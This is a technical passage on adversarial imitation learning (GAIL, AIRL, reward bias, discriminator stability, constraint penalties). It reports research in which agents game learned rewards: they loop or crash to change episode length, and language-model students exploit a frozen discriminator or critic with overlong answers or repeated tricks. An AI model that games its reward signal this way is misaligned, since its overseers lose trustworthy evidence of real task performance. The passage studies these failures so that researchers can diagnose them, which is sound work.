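Here s′ is the state after s. The terms in h nearly cancel along a trajectory, because each state's h is added once and subtracted once. These terms can capture which moves lead towards the goal, leaving g to describe which states are good in themselves. Fu and colleagues prove that g equals the true reward plus a constant if the environment is deterministic, the true reward depends only on the state, and the states are sufficiently connected.

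They tested this by using AIRL to learn a reward for a four-legged robot, then shrinking and disabling its two front legs and training a new policy on the learned reward. The new policy scored 130, while one trained on the true reward scored 316. A GAIL policy carried over unchanged scored −59. It could not adapt to the altered robot because GAIL leaves no usable reward to retrain on. When nothing changed between training and testing, neither method had a clear lead. GAIL scored 1,359 and AIRL 1,239 on the intact robot, and GAIL scored 1,643 and AIRL 1,840 on HalfCheetah.

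The unknown constant is harmless only if the agent cannot change how long an episode lasts.

### Why a positive reward can teach an agent to loop

When an episode ends, the rewards stop, so most programs in effect give the agent 0 for every step it might have taken afterwards. If the reward is always positive, the agent can collect more by prolonging the episode, and if it is always negative, the agent can avoid further penalties by ending the episode early. *Reward bias* is this preference for longer or shorter episodes, which comes from the sign of the reward and not from the demonstrations.

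The bridge example hides the problem, since each trip takes two steps and nobody can turn back. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* exposes it with a world of three states, here called A, B and the goal. From A the agent can only move to B. From B it can move back to A or on to the goal, where the episode ends. The expert goes from A to B to the goal. Another agent goes from A to B, back to A, to B again and then to the goal. Counting each move as a share of the route gives the optimal discriminator:

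| Move | Share of expert's moves | Share of looping agent's moves | D* | −ln(1 − D*) | ln D* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A to B | 1/2 | 2/4 | 1/2 | 0.69 | −0.69 |
| B to A | 0 | 1/4 | 0 | 0 | −∞ |
| B to goal | 1/2 | 1/4 | 2/3 | 1.10 | −0.41 |

With a discount factor of 0.99, −ln(1 − D) gives these totals:

- Direct route: 0.69 + 0.99 × 1.10 = 1.78
- Route with one loop: 0.69 + 0 + 0.99² × 0.69 + 0.99³ × 1.10 = 2.44

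The loop wins even though the discriminator gives the step back to A the lowest possible reward. That step earns nothing, but it lets the agent collect the 0.69 for moving from A to B a second time, and it delays the final reward by only two steps. With these rewards held fixed, an agent that never went to the goal would collect 34.8. The loop loses only if the discount factor is below about 0.73, much lower than the values researchers normally use. (The paper prints the two positive rewards as 0.3 and 0.477, which are base-10 logarithms. Changing the base rescales every reward equally, so the loop still wins.)

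Training the discriminator further does not help. However many times the agent loops, the move from A to B makes up half of its moves and half of the expert's, so D stays at 1/2 for that move. Perfect imitation is also unstable. An agent that copies the expert exactly gets 0.69 per step, for a total of 1.38, but it could get 2.05 by adding one unrewarded step back. GAIL's theory does not rule this out, because it compares how policies distribute their visits, and here the agent can also change the number of visits.

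Jena and colleagues extend the argument to an expert path of any length. They assume an ideal discriminator that gives a fixed positive reward for each expert action and 0 for any other. Just before the goal, the agent can take the last expert step and collect one more reward, or alternate forever between a non-expert action and an expert one. Alternating is worth γ/(1 − γ²) times as much as finishing, so it is worth more whenever γ is above 0.618, and about 50 times as much at γ = 0.99.

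### Why a negative reward can teach an agent to give up

With ln D as the reward, looping in the three-state world earns less than taking the direct route. The direct route's total reward is −1.09. The loop's is negative infinity, or −6.3 if the discriminator outputs 0.01 for the step back instead of 0. Even if the discriminator's output for that step were close to 1, the loop would earn less, because it adds steps and no step has a positive reward.

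The same property is harmful when the task is to keep going. For example, a walking robot's episode might end when it falls. Early in training its movements look nothing like the expert's, so D might be 0.1, which gives a reward of −2.30 per step. Ten steps of clumsy walking total about −22 after discounting, while falling at once gives −2.30. Falling can still give a higher return even when the robot has learned to walk exactly like the expert. D is then 0.5 and the reward is −0.69 per step, or about −44 over 100 steps after discounting, while a clumsy fall on the first step, with D = 0.01, gives −4.6.

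The neutral reward also encourages the robot to fall, but only at the start of training. At D = 0.1 the reward is −2.20 per step, so the untrained robot gains by ending the episode early. A perfect imitator receives zero reward per step and has no reason to fall, but the robot must stay upright long enough to learn to imitate that well. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* notes that AIRL agents commonly end episodes early because of these negative rewards.

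In *Toward Efficient and Robust Behavior Models for Multi-Agent Driving Simulation*, Konstantinidis, Sackmann and colleagues (2025) trained simulated drivers with the AIRL reward and ended a vehicle's episode if it crashed or left the road. The discriminator usually identified the simulated drivers correctly, so their average reward was negative. This gave them an incentive to end their episodes as soon as possible, and crashing was one way to do it.

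### How much the sign can do by itself

An agent might therefore seem to imitate an expert when it is only responding to the reward's sign. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* tested this on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, with an untrained discriminator that always output 0.5. The agent saw no demonstrations, so all it had to learn from was a constant reward of 0.69 at every step. It scored around 1,000, which is about a third of the expert's score and more than behavioural cloning achieved. The episode ends if the robot falls, so rewarding the agent for lasting longer taught it a good part of the task.

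Jena and colleagues ran the complementary test in five small grid worlds where the agent should finish quickly:

- In Empty, the agent walks to a goal.
- In DoorKey, it must first pick up a key and unlock a door.
- In GoToDoor, opening any of four doors ends the episode, but only the red one counts as success.
- In RedBlueDoors, it must open the red door and then the blue one, and opening the blue one ends the episode.
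- In DistShift, it must reach a goal without touching lava, which also ends the episode.

The expert supplied 1,000 demonstrations of about ten steps each. The table shows the share of episodes in which the agent completed the task.

| Reward | Empty | DoorKey | GoToDoor | RedBlueDoors | DistShift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −ln(1 − D) | 0.03 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Constant +0.69, no demonstrations | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
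| ln D | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| Constant −0.69, no demonstrations | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0 | 0.65 |
| Absorbing-state reward | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.26 | 0.70 | 0.76 |
| ln D − ln(1 − D) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.97 |

With the positive formula, the demonstrations made almost no difference, because the agents kept going until time ran out. With a constant penalty and no demonstrations, the agents solved Empty every time, since reaching the goal was the only way to stop the penalty. They did worse in tasks where a wrong action could also end the episode. Jena and colleagues explain that in GoToDoor the agent goes to the nearest door, which is red a quarter of the time. (They give the success rate as 0.25 in their text and 0.38 in their table.) In RedBlueDoors, where opening the blue door ends the episode even if the red door is still closed, agents trained with the constant penalty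 never succeeded. The agent could learn to open the red door first only from the demonstrations.

These results cast some doubt on the 2016 experiments. GAIL's largest leads over cloning came on walking and running tasks, most of which end an episode when the robot falls. Part of the lead may have come from a positive reward that would have kept the robot upright even without an expert. That cannot explain the whole lead, because a constant reward on Hopper reached a third of the expert's score, while GAIL matched the expert. GAIL also matched the expert on HalfCheetah, where episodes have a fixed length.

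### Learning a reward for the time after the end

*Discriminator-Actor-Critic* removes the assumption that everything after an episode ends is worth 0. When an episode ends, in training or in a demonstration, the program moves the agent to an artificial *absorbing state*, which it never leaves. The discriminator scores this state like any other, using one extra input that is 1 in the absorbing state and 0 elsewhere. If the expert tends to finish early, the absorbing state looks expert-like and earns a good reward. If the expert never falls, a robot that falls enters a state that appears in no demonstration.

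In the three-state world, this change reverses the result. With discounted visits and −ln(1 − D), the optimal discriminator gives a reward of 0.41 for moving from A to B, 0 for moving back, and 0.70 for reaching the goal and for each step spent there afterwards. The direct route is now worth 70.0 and the loop 69.0, because looping delays the rewards at the goal. For the walking robot under ln D, a fall no longer stops the penalties. If D is 0.01 in the absorbing state, staying there forever adds about −456 to the return.

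The method worked in a demanding test where a simulated robot arm had to reach for a block or push one block next to another. People supplied 600 demonstrations through a virtual-reality headset. The arm completely failed to learn the task with the reward −ln(1 − D) and no absorbing state, but learned it quickly with the absorbing state.

Orsini and colleagues provide better evidence. They trained more than 500,000 agents on ten tasks while varying dozens of design choices. In five of the tasks, episodes vary in length, and longer episodes are associated with better behaviour. On these tasks, −ln(1 − D) did much better than the other formulas without an absorbing state, but this advantage disappeared when one was added. This means that much of the advantage had come from the reward's sign rather than from imitation.

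Once the bias was gone, the best formula depended on whether the demonstrations came from a program or from people. The neutral reward did best on every task with a program as the expert, with ln D close behind. On the two tasks with human demonstrations, opening a door and hammering a nail, −ln(1 − D) did best. The people had stopped whenever they considered the task done, while the agent's episodes always lasted 200 steps, so an exact match may have been impossible. Orsini and colleagues suspect that the Jensen–Shannon divergence works better in this case because its penalty for a mismatch is bounded. Two tasks are weak evidence for that explanation, but the result is a reason not to choose a formula from tests on artificial experts alone.

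The absorbing state also has a weakness, because every ending leads to the same one. With D = 0.5 and a positive reward of 0.69 per step, staying there forever is worth about 69 at a discount factor of 0.99, whichever door the agent opened. The right door differs from the wrong one only in the few steps before the end, which are worth a few points at most, so the agent can collect nearly the full amount by opening any door. In the GoToDoor grid world, Jena and colleagues got a success rate of 0.26, no better than guessing. They used their own version of the method, which learned only from fresh experience, so their results may understate how well the original algorithm performs. Both versions still have the problem of a single shared ending, which matters for safety because reaching a goal and falling into lava both end an episode.

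### Centring the reward on zero

Jena and colleagues recommend the neutral reward instead. With their ideal discriminator, each expert action receives a fixed reward and each wrong action receives a penalty of the same size. An agent that alternates between wrong and expert actions before the goal starts with a penalty that later rewards never make up for, so it does better to finish. Ending the episode early with a wrong action also earns less than completing the expert's path. In their grid worlds, the neutral reward had the best or joint best success rate every time.

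Its margin over ln D was narrow, though. Each success rate comes from 60 episodes, 20 from each of three training runs, so the gaps in the last three worlds are about two, five and seven episodes. The evidence that it beats −ln(1 − D), which almost never succeeded, is much stronger.

The argument shows that the expert's path earns the most, but not that an untrained agent will find it. When the agent is untrained, a real discriminator outputs values below 0.5 nearly everywhere, so nearly every step earns a negative reward. Wang (2021), in *Reward function shape exploration in adversarial imitation learning*, compared eight reward formulas on six standard control tasks, and the failures fit this explanation. The scores below are for agents that learned from five demonstrations, on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 is roughly the expert's level.

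| Reward | Ant | BipedalWalker | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Reacher | Walker2d |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −ln(1 − D) | 1.10 | 0.97 | 1.10 | 1.01 | 0.91 | 1.07 |
| ln D | 0.01 | 0.02 | 1.10 | 0.00 | 0.89 | 0.00 |
| ln D − ln(1 − D) | 0.01 | 0.32 | 1.11 | 0.00 | 0.91 | 0.00 |

The choice of formula barely mattered on HalfCheetah and Reacher, where episodes have a fixed length. In the other four tasks, a fall ends the episode, and both formulas that can go negative did badly. Three other positive rewards, D, D² and √D, did about as well as −ln(1 − D), so the exact shape seems less important than the sign. But a positive reward doesn't always work, since e^D, which gives at least 1 for any action however unlike the expert's, failed on Ant.

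Wang concludes that the bias of positive rewards may be less widespread than people had imagined. Wang's tasks favour that conclusion, because in most of them an episode that ends early means the agent has fallen. Jena and colleagues chose tasks where ending early usually means success, and found the reverse. The learning algorithm also matters. On BipedalWalker, the neutral reward worked well with a method that reuses old experience and poorly with one that doesn't. A neutral reward is therefore a reasonable choice once the agent can survive for a while, but it does not eliminate reward bias.

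### Shifting the reward or fixing the length

A designer who knows whether long or short episodes are better can add a constant to the reward. In the driving work, an earlier project had added 5 to each step, which makes the AIRL reward positive whenever D is above about 0.007. Konstantinidis and colleagues found this fragile. A more accurate discriminator gives lower rewards, so the same constant leaves the agent with less reason to avoid a crash. They replaced it with an offset that changes during training:

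offset = target average reward − current average reward

If the target is 1 and the agent's average reward is −3, the program adds 4 to the reward at each step. If the discriminator improves and the average falls to −6, the program adds 7. The incentive to stay on the road no longer depends on how good the discriminator is.

Robots that handle objects need the opposite shift. *Coherent Off-Policy Improvement of Large Behavior Models with Learned Rewards* (2026) describes agents that never complete the task because they keep collecting positive rewards. Its method, which derives the reward from a policy instead of a discriminator, sets an upper limit on the reward and subtracts that limit, so the reward at every step is negative. Both shifts are sensible, but they build in the designer's knowledge of the task, so an agent trained with one may avoid crashes without having learned to do so from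 the expert.

Making every episode the same length removes the bias, because a constant added to each step's reward then changes every episode's total by the same amount. An agent that reaches the goal early stays in the environment until time runs out. In the three-state world, it would wait at the goal and the discriminator would score the waiting. The demonstrations must also continue to the fixed length, or the agent faces the mismatch that Orsini and colleagues found with human experts.

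*imitation* (2022), which presents an open-source library of that name, advises researchers to avoid environments with variable-length episodes because these have confounded earlier evaluations. The library's documentation adds that the rule for ending an episode already contains information about the task. In CartPole, where the agent balances a pole and the episode ends if the pole falls, a learner only has to discover whether the reward is positive or negative. The documentation notes that absorbing states let every algorithm exploit this information equally well, but they don't remove it. Fixed-length episodes do remove it, though they suit benchmarks better than physical robots, which cannot always continue after a fall.

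### What current software does

The imitation library's version of GAIL labels the expert 1, the reverse of the 2016 paper, and uses −ln(1 − D) as the reward, computed from the discriminator's score. Its documentation derives the change of labels and sign. By default, the library raises an error when training GAIL or AIRL on variable-length episodes. The published procedure for *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* combines two of the remedies, the neutral reward and an absorbing state.

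ML-Agents, a toolkit for training characters in the Unity game engine, also gives positive rewards for resembling the expert. Unity's *ML Agents Overview* warns that this encourages an agent to stay alive as long as possible, which conflicts with tasks such as pushing a block to a goal. For such tasks, it recommends combining a weak GAIL reward with a separate reward for completing the task, and weakening the GAIL reward further if the agent seems to ignore the task.

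## Keeping the training stable and checking the imitation

Even a well-chosen reward formula is useless if the discriminator's output is uninformative. GAIL trains the discriminator and the policy against each other, and a run can fail while its usual statistics look normal.

### How training fails

Training can fail if the discriminator becomes too accurate. Suppose it separates the demonstrations from the agent's pairs almost perfectly, and outputs 0.001 for one of the agent's actions and 0.002 for another. Under −ln(1 − D), the rewards are about 0.001 and 0.002, and the difference is lost in the noise of the policy updates. Under ln D, the rewards are −6.9 and −6.2, which differ enough to learn from. But ln D has no lower limit, and an output of one in a million gives −13.8. In either case, the training logs show discriminator accuracy near 100%, with rewards that stay near 0 or keep falling.

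The discriminator can also rely on a difference between the expert and the agent that is irrelevant to the task. Sohm, Ramachandran and D'Andrea (*KlaskTron-IL*, 2026) used GAIL to train an agent to play Klask, a tabletop game in which each player steers a peg with a magnet under the board and tries to knock a ball into the opponent's goal. The expert was a program whose speed commands never exceeded 0.2 metres per second. The agent could command 1 metre per second, and did so on 99.65% of steps. A discriminator could separate the two by speed alone, and would then reward slow movement instead of good play.

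The same experiment shows that good training statistics don't guarantee good imitation. The discriminator's loss was about 0.68 and its accuracy 55–60%, close to the 0.69 and 50% that a perfect imitator would produce, yet the agent drifted passively towards the centre of the board and played badly. To see what the discriminator had learned, Sohm and colleagues took recorded expert moves and varied only the distance between peg and ball. The discriminator's output fell steadily as the distance grew, so it had learned that experts stay near the ball, but the output fell only from 0.52 to 0.50. With GAIL's usual formula, the reward was therefore 0.74 beside the ball and 0.69 far from it.

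Sohm and colleagues do not claim that this nearly flat reward caused the poor play, because the difference in speed may have mattered more. A discriminator that made full use of speed would have been right almost every time, so an accuracy of 55–60% suggests a weak discriminator rather than a good imitator. The researchers had deliberately held it back by pausing its training whenever it recognised more than 75% of the agent's moves.

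The third fault is cycling. The policy finds behaviour that the discriminator misclassifies, the discriminator corrects the mistake, and the policy moves on to another behaviour. As the discriminator adapts to the new behaviour, it may lose what it learned about the first, and the policy can go back to the first. The agent's return then swings up and down instead of settling.

### Restraining the discriminator

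The usual remedy for an overconfident discriminator is to limit how sharply its output can change between similar inputs. A *gradient penalty* does this by adding a term to the loss, usually (‖∇‖ − 1)², where ‖∇‖ is the steepness of the discriminator's output at points between the expert's pairs and the agent's. The output then changes gradually from one set to the other, which gives the policy a slope to follow. *Spectral normalisation* builds a similar limit into the network by rescaling each layer so that it cannot magnify differences between inputs. Two older techniques from supervised learning also discourage memorising. *Dropout* switches off random parts of the network during training, and *weight decay* keeps the weights small.

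The best evidence on these remedies comes from Orsini and colleagues, who compared more than 500,000 agents. Most papers change one component and keep the rest fixed, so a remedy may look good only because the other settings happen to suit it. To avoid this, Orsini and colleagues drew 57 settings at random for each of the first 120,000 agents, dropped the clearly bad options, and trained another 250,000. For each option they report the 95th percentile of performance, roughly what a researcher could expect after trying 13 random configurations. They average performance over all of training, so agents that learn faster score higher.

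Spectral normalisation was the best discriminator regulariser overall, with gradient penalties, dropout and weight decay tied just behind it. This surprised Orsini and colleagues because they had never seen dropout or weight decay used in adversarial imitation. On the four easiest tasks, all walking or running, a well-tuned agent did very well without regularisation, but it mattered on Humanoid and on tasks with a five-fingered robot hand. Without explicit regularisation, the discriminator worked best with a learning rate 100 to 300 times lower than the policy's, so slow training seems to have a regularising effect too.

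Rescaling the inputs to a common range often had a larger effect than the choice of reward formula or reinforcement learning algorithm, and it could help or harm depending on the task. Starting from a cloned policy, which Ho and Ermon had suggested to reduce the practice needed, helped very little. The cloned policy quickly got worse because its first rewards came from an untrained discriminator.

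Theory has begun to explain why regularisation helps. In *Provable Benefits of Regularization*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) analyse an algorithm that regularises both the reward and the policy. They prove that its error shrinks in proportion to 1/K + 1/N, where K is the number of practice episodes and N the number of demonstrations. Halving the error therefore takes twice as many episodes and demonstrations, whereas at a rate of 1/√N it would take four times as many demonstrations. This error includes the regularisation terms, so the theorem does not directly bound how much true reward the agent loses.

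Diffusion-based discriminators replace the classifier with a diffusion model, which learns to remove noise from its training examples and does this well only for inputs that resemble them. Its error on a state-action pair can therefore indicate how expert-like the pair is. Sohm and colleagues suggest this design as a remedy for GAIL's brittleness but do not test it on Klask, and Orsini and colleagues' comparison predates it. The case for it is thus weaker than the case for spectral normalisation, which is also much simpler to add.

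### Reusing old experience

The original GAIL discards each batch of the agent's experience after one round of updates. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* keeps all the experience in a *replay buffer* and trains both networks from it. It uses an *off-policy* reinforcement learning algorithm, which can learn from actions chosen by earlier versions of the policy. Whenever the program draws an old step, it recalculates the reward with the latest discriminator, so outdated rewards do not accumulate.

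On simulated robots this cut the required practice about tenfold on average. GAIL could need as many as 25 million steps, while the new method outperformed it on every task within the first million. A robot that makes ten decisions a second would take 29 days to complete 25 million steps and 28 hours to complete one million. Orsini and colleagues also found that three off-policy algorithms all needed far less practice than the one on-policy method they tried, and that the discriminator did best with the largest possible buffer of past behaviour.

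With the buffer, the discriminator compares the expert with a mixture of all the agent's past policies instead of the current policy alone. Correcting for this would require weighting each old step by how likely the current policy is to produce it. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* omits these weights because they are hard to estimate, and reports that the method works well without them.

In the bridge example, suppose half the buffer comes from an early agent that took the upper bridge one time in five, and half from a later agent that always takes it. The average is 0.6, so the optimal output for the upper bridge is 1/(1 + 0.6), or 0.63, even though the current agent imitates perfectly. An output of 0.5 therefore no longer indicates successful imitation. But the buffer also keeps old crossings of the lower bridge in the training data after the agent stops going there. The discriminator continues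 to train on these crossings, which no expert made, so its output for them stays near 0. This is useful for keeping the discriminator as a record of what the expert avoided.

### Damping the oscillation

*C-GAIL* (Luo, Pearce and colleagues, 2024) treats training as a physical system that should come to rest with the policy equal to the expert's and D at 1/2 everywhere. It proves that training cannot rest there if the objective includes an entropy bonus, which rewards randomness. When D is 1/2 everywhere, every action earns the same reward, so only the entropy bonus still influences the policy. An agent that had correctly learned to turn left 80% of the time would drift towards 50%.

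That cannot fully explain why GAIL oscillates. Ho and Ermon used no entropy bonus on most of their tasks, and a steady pull towards randomness would move the resting point without necessarily causing swings. But the analysis led to a simple remedy, which is to subtract this term from the discriminator's objective:

(k/2)(D − 1/2)²

The term pulls every discriminator output towards 1/2, and k sets how strongly. Luo and colleagues prove that training settles in a simplified setting with one time step, if the policy's objective also gets a correction. That correction requires the expert's action probabilities, which GAIL is trying to learn, so the practical version changes only the discriminator and has no guarantee that training will settle.

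The term still worked well in their tests. Adding it to *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* made training on Hopper converge five times faster and reduced the swings on Ant about tenfold. The table gives average returns, with standard deviations, for ordinary GAIL with the term added.

| Task | Expert | Cloning | GAIL | C-GAIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 2408 ± 110 | 1937 ± 227 | 2087 ± 187 | 2411 ± 21 |
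| HalfCheetah | 3465 ± 162 | 3465 ± 151 | 3293 ± 239 | 3435 ± 50 |
| Hopper | 2631 ± 19 | 2830 ± 265 | 2579 ± 85 | 2636 ± 8 |
| Swimmer | 298 ± 1 | 298 ± 1 | 295 ± 3 | 298 ± 0 |
| Walker2d | 2631 ± 112 | 2672 ± 95 | 2589 ± 121 | 2633 ± 12 |

C-GAIL mostly improves consistency. On the four tasks other than Ant, GAIL was already close to the expert, and cloning equalled or beat C-GAIL.

The term can weaken ln D as a penalty, because a setting that steadies training can also penalize a forbidden action only as much as an unusual one. For an action that the agent takes and the expert never does, the discriminator's best output is still 0 when k is 2 or below. With k = 10, the strongest setting that Luo and colleagues tried, the best output is 0.35, and ln D is only −1.06.

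Chirra, Teoh and colleagues (2025), in *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning*, search for a reward formula that makes training more stable. A language model combines existing formulas into new ones, written as code, and the search trains an agent on each. It keeps the formulas whose agents end up closest to the expert in *Wasserstein distance*, which measures how far one set of behaviour has to shift to match another. The search ran on a simplified Space Invaders game, and the winning formula then outperformed the GAIL and AIRL rewards on other games and on simulated robots. No theory shows that training with this formula converges, and all the experts were trained programs.

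### Whether artificial experts mislead

Such experts are the norm in this field because they are cheap and consistent. Orsini and colleagues tested whether they are a fair substitute for people by training on both kinds of demonstration for the door and hammer tasks. The best settings differed in more than the reward formula:

- With human demonstrations, restraining the discriminator helped more, and smaller, more slowly trained discriminators did better. This suggests that people's quirks are easier to memorise than a program's.
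- Showing the discriminator the expert's actions as well as the states usually helped with artificial experts, but hurt with human ones.
- Spectral normalisation lost its lead to a loss function that allows for some of the agent's behaviour being as good as the expert's already.

People also pause to think during demonstrations. A person holding a hammer may stay still for many steps before striking, so the most common action in that state is to do nothing, even though the task requires the rare strike. Some of the hammering demonstrations scored so low that Orsini and colleagues suspect the person failed.

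On these two tasks, the ranking of methods changed with the source of the demonstrations, which weakens most of the evidence in this section, including the results for C-GAIL. Someone who plans to train on human demonstrations should also tune on human data.

### Checks to run

No single statistic can confirm that an agent has learned from the expert, but a few inexpensive checks rule out the common failures.

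- **True return.** Where the task's real reward is known, measure it. The discriminator's reward is no substitute, because it depends on the discriminator as well as on the agent. A useless discriminator that outputs 0.5 for everything gives the same reward as perfect imitation. Where the real reward is unknown, the Wasserstein distance between the agent's states and the expert's is a partial replacement.
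- **Held-out demonstrations.** Keep some demonstrations out of training and compare the discriminator's outputs on them with its outputs on the rest. If it gives 0.95 to the demonstrations it trained on and 0.5 to the others, it has memorised its examples.
- **A fresh classifier.** Accuracy near 50% can mean a good agent or a poor discriminator. To find out which, train a new and larger classifier on the expert's behaviour and the finished agent's, and test it on data it has not seen. On Klask, such a classifier could have used the peg's speed to expose the agent at once.
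- **Episode length.** If the agent's episodes are much longer or shorter than the expert's, suspect reward bias.
- **A constant reward.** Train one agent on the same fixed number at every step, with no demonstrations. Only the improvement over this agent can count as imitation.
- **Cloning on all the data.** Many benchmarks keep only every twentieth step of each demonstration to make the task harder. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* notes that cloning competes with GAIL when it gets the full recordings, so a practitioner who has them should try cloning first.

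Varying one input at a time, as Sohm and colleagues did with the distance to the ball, can also show what the discriminator responds to. However, a sensible response to one feature does not mean the reward as a whole is useful.

### Discriminators as rewards for language models

In 2025 and 2026, researchers applied the same idea to language models. The prompt replaces the state, and the whole answer replaces the action. Since each answer gets one reward, the model cannot increase its total reward by adding steps, but it can still learn to produce answers that the discriminator overrates.

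Chi, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, use the method for *distillation*, which trains a small "student" model to imitate a larger "teacher". Their teacher was OpenAI's GPT-5-Chat, and outsiders can see its answers but not its word probabilities. The usual approach is to train the student directly on those answers, which amounts to behavioural cloning. In their alternative, *generative adversarial distillation*, the student writes eight answers of its own to each of about 200,000 prompts. The discriminator, a copy of the student that outputs a score, learns to score the teacher's answer to each prompt above the student's. Training makes the student's higher-scoring answers more likely.

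Another model, GPT-4o, graded the results against reference answers, with 50 meaning equal quality. These are the figures for the largest student, which has 14 billion parameters, on held-out prompts from the same source as the training data:

| Model | Score | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Student before training | 50.0 | 322 |
| Student trained on the teacher's answers | 50.6 | 319 |
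| Student trained with the discriminator | 52.1 | 439 |
| Teacher | 51.7 | 329 |

When Chi and colleagues trained the discriminator first and then froze it, the student learned to exploit it. After about 300 steps, the student was writing answers of up to 1,300 tokens, nothing like the teacher's. When the discriminator kept training alongside the student, Chi and colleagues saw no sign of exploitation over thousands of steps. Learned constraints that rely on a frozen discriminator could be exploited in the same way.

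The lengths in the table make the second finding less clear. The student's answers were a third longer than the teacher's, which is odd for a model trained to imitate, and a grader that favours longer answers would have given them higher scores. Chi and colleagues also chose which version of each model to report partly by whether its answers were an acceptable length, which would hide some exploitation. In nearly all comparisons, human judges preferred the new method's answers more than half the time, so length is unlikely to explain the whole gain.

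Some lessons from robotics carried over. Using a discriminator larger than the student did not help, but training the discriminator before adversarial training began added 1.8 points for a 7-billion-parameter student. This fits Orsini and colleagues' finding that an untrained discriminator spoils a good starting policy.

In *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation*, Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues (2026) found that old experience also helped. They filled half of each discriminator batch with the student's earlier answers, but trained the student only on new ones. This raised average scores by 1.0 to 2.0 points across two students and three automatic graders. In the one run they analysed in detail, the discriminator's accuracy on new answers fell below chance six times without the old answers and once with them. The discriminator still picked out the teacher's answer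 about 90% of the time on average, so the students were still far from perfect imitators. In a separate comparison, the original method beat direct training on the teacher's answers by an average of 0.1 to 2.4 points, depending on the student and the grader.

*Escaping the Verifier* (Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov, 2025) uses the approach to teach reasoning from expert answers that do not show the reasoning. A single model acts as both policy and critic. The policy reasons and then answers. The critic is given the policy's answer and the expert's, reasons about them, and either picks one as the expert's or declares a tie. The policy receives a reward of 1 if the critic picks the policy's answer and 0.6 for a tie. The table compares this method with training directly on the expert's answers and, where possible, with training on rewards from a program that checks the answers.

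| Task | Trained on expert answers | Critic as reward | Checker as reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making 24 from four numbers | 40.7% | 54.4% | 57.7% |
| Mathematics problems | 42.3% | 57.5% | 66.2% |
| Poems preferred to the expert's | 5.9% | 25.0% | none available |

Here too the policy learned to exploit the critic, even though the critic kept training. When Cai and colleagues removed the buffer of past answers, the policy cycled through a fixed set of tricks that the critic kept forgetting. After about 300 steps the critic's own reward swung violently, and it eventually labelled every pair a tie. The smallest model's accuracy on the mathematics problems dropped from 41.3% to 35.4%, about the same as training on the expert's answers. With the buffer, training on the number puzzles and mathematics was stable, and because a program checked the final answers, exploiting the critic cannot explain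 the gains. The poems had no such check, and their rewards kept oscillating even with the buffer. Their judge was another language model, GPT-5, so the 25% is weaker evidence of real improvement.

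## Adding a known reward and using the discriminator as a constraint

GAIL does not use a task reward, but a designer often has a nominal reward and needs the demonstrations only for the constraints that this reward leaves out. One way to combine the two is to add the logarithm of the discriminator's output to the nominal reward as a penalty.

### GAIL-Constraint

Anwar and colleagues introduced this combination in 2021 and called it GAIL-Constraint, but they did not recommend it. They had their own method for learning constraints, based on maximum likelihood, and wanted to compare it with GAIL. Their method knows the nominal reward and GAIL does not, so to make the comparison fairer they built a version of GAIL that knows it too. The agent in this version maximises

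r(s,a) + ln ζ(s,a)

Here r is the nominal reward. The *permission function* ζ (zeta) is a neural network with a sigmoid output, meant to be near 1 where a state-action pair is allowed and near 0 where it is forbidden. Only ζ is learned. It is GAIL's discriminator D, except that its output is meant to indicate whether a pair is allowed instead of estimating whether the expert or the learner produced it.

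The procedure is GAIL's training loop with a different reward. The demonstrations come from an expert who pursues the nominal reward while respecting the unknown constraints. Each round trains ζ towards 1 on the expert's state-action pairs and towards 0 on the agent's. The agent then receives a reward of r + ln ζ for each of its pairs, and reinforcement learning uses these rewards to improve the policy.

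Gaurav and colleagues, who also used the method as a baseline, write the reward as r + ln(1 − c), where c is 0 for an allowed pair and 1 for a forbidden one. This is the same formula, since c = 1 − ζ. Liu, Luo and colleagues (2022) call the method generative adversarial constraint learning (GACL) in *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, and also use it as a baseline for their own method.

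The discriminator need not see everything the agent sees. For highway driving, Gaurav and colleagues gave it only the car's speed and the distance to the car in front. This stops ζ from telling expert and agent apart by an irrelevant habit, such as the peg's speed in Klask, which a discriminator could have used. However, the designer must already know roughly which quantities the constraint involves.

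### What the penalty costs

| ζ | c = 1 − ζ | ln ζ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.69 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | −2.30 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | −4.61 |
| 0.001 | 0.999 | −6.91 |

As ζ falls from 0.1 to 0.001, the penalty triples, although c rises by only a tenth. As in pure imitation, ln ζ is never positive, so the discriminator can only lower the reward. GAIL's original formula, −ln(1 − ζ), would not work as a constraint because it leaves a forbidden pair with its full nominal reward.

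As ζ approaches 0, ln ζ approaches minus infinity, so a single pair with ζ = 0 would make a trajectory's total reward minus infinity, however much the agent earned elsewhere. Any policy with a chance of taking such a pair would therefore have an expected return of minus infinity. If at least one policy can avoid all such pairs, the best policy never takes one, which is what a hard constraint requires. Liu and colleagues point out that this needs no constrained optimisation technique. Any ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm will work, with no budget to choose or Lagrange multiplier to adjust.

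Classical optimisation uses the same expression as a *log barrier*, a term that falls to minus infinity at the edge of the permitted region and so keeps the search inside. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) derives a barrier of this kind with an adjustable weight β on the logarithm. Classical barrier methods gradually shrink this weight until the barrier hardly affects choices well inside the permitted region. GAIL-Constraint keeps the weight fixed at 1, so its penalty continues to affect permitted behaviour.

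### How large the penalty has to be

In practice the penalty is finite because a sigmoid's output is never exactly 0 or 1, as *Confidence Aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Subramanian, Liu and colleagues, 2024) notes. When the network's score z is very negative, ln ζ is almost equal to z, so the penalty is about as large as the score's magnitude. A penalty of 20 on one pair requires a ζ of about two in a billion. Weight decay and spectral normalisation, which keep training stable, make such extreme scores harder to reach.

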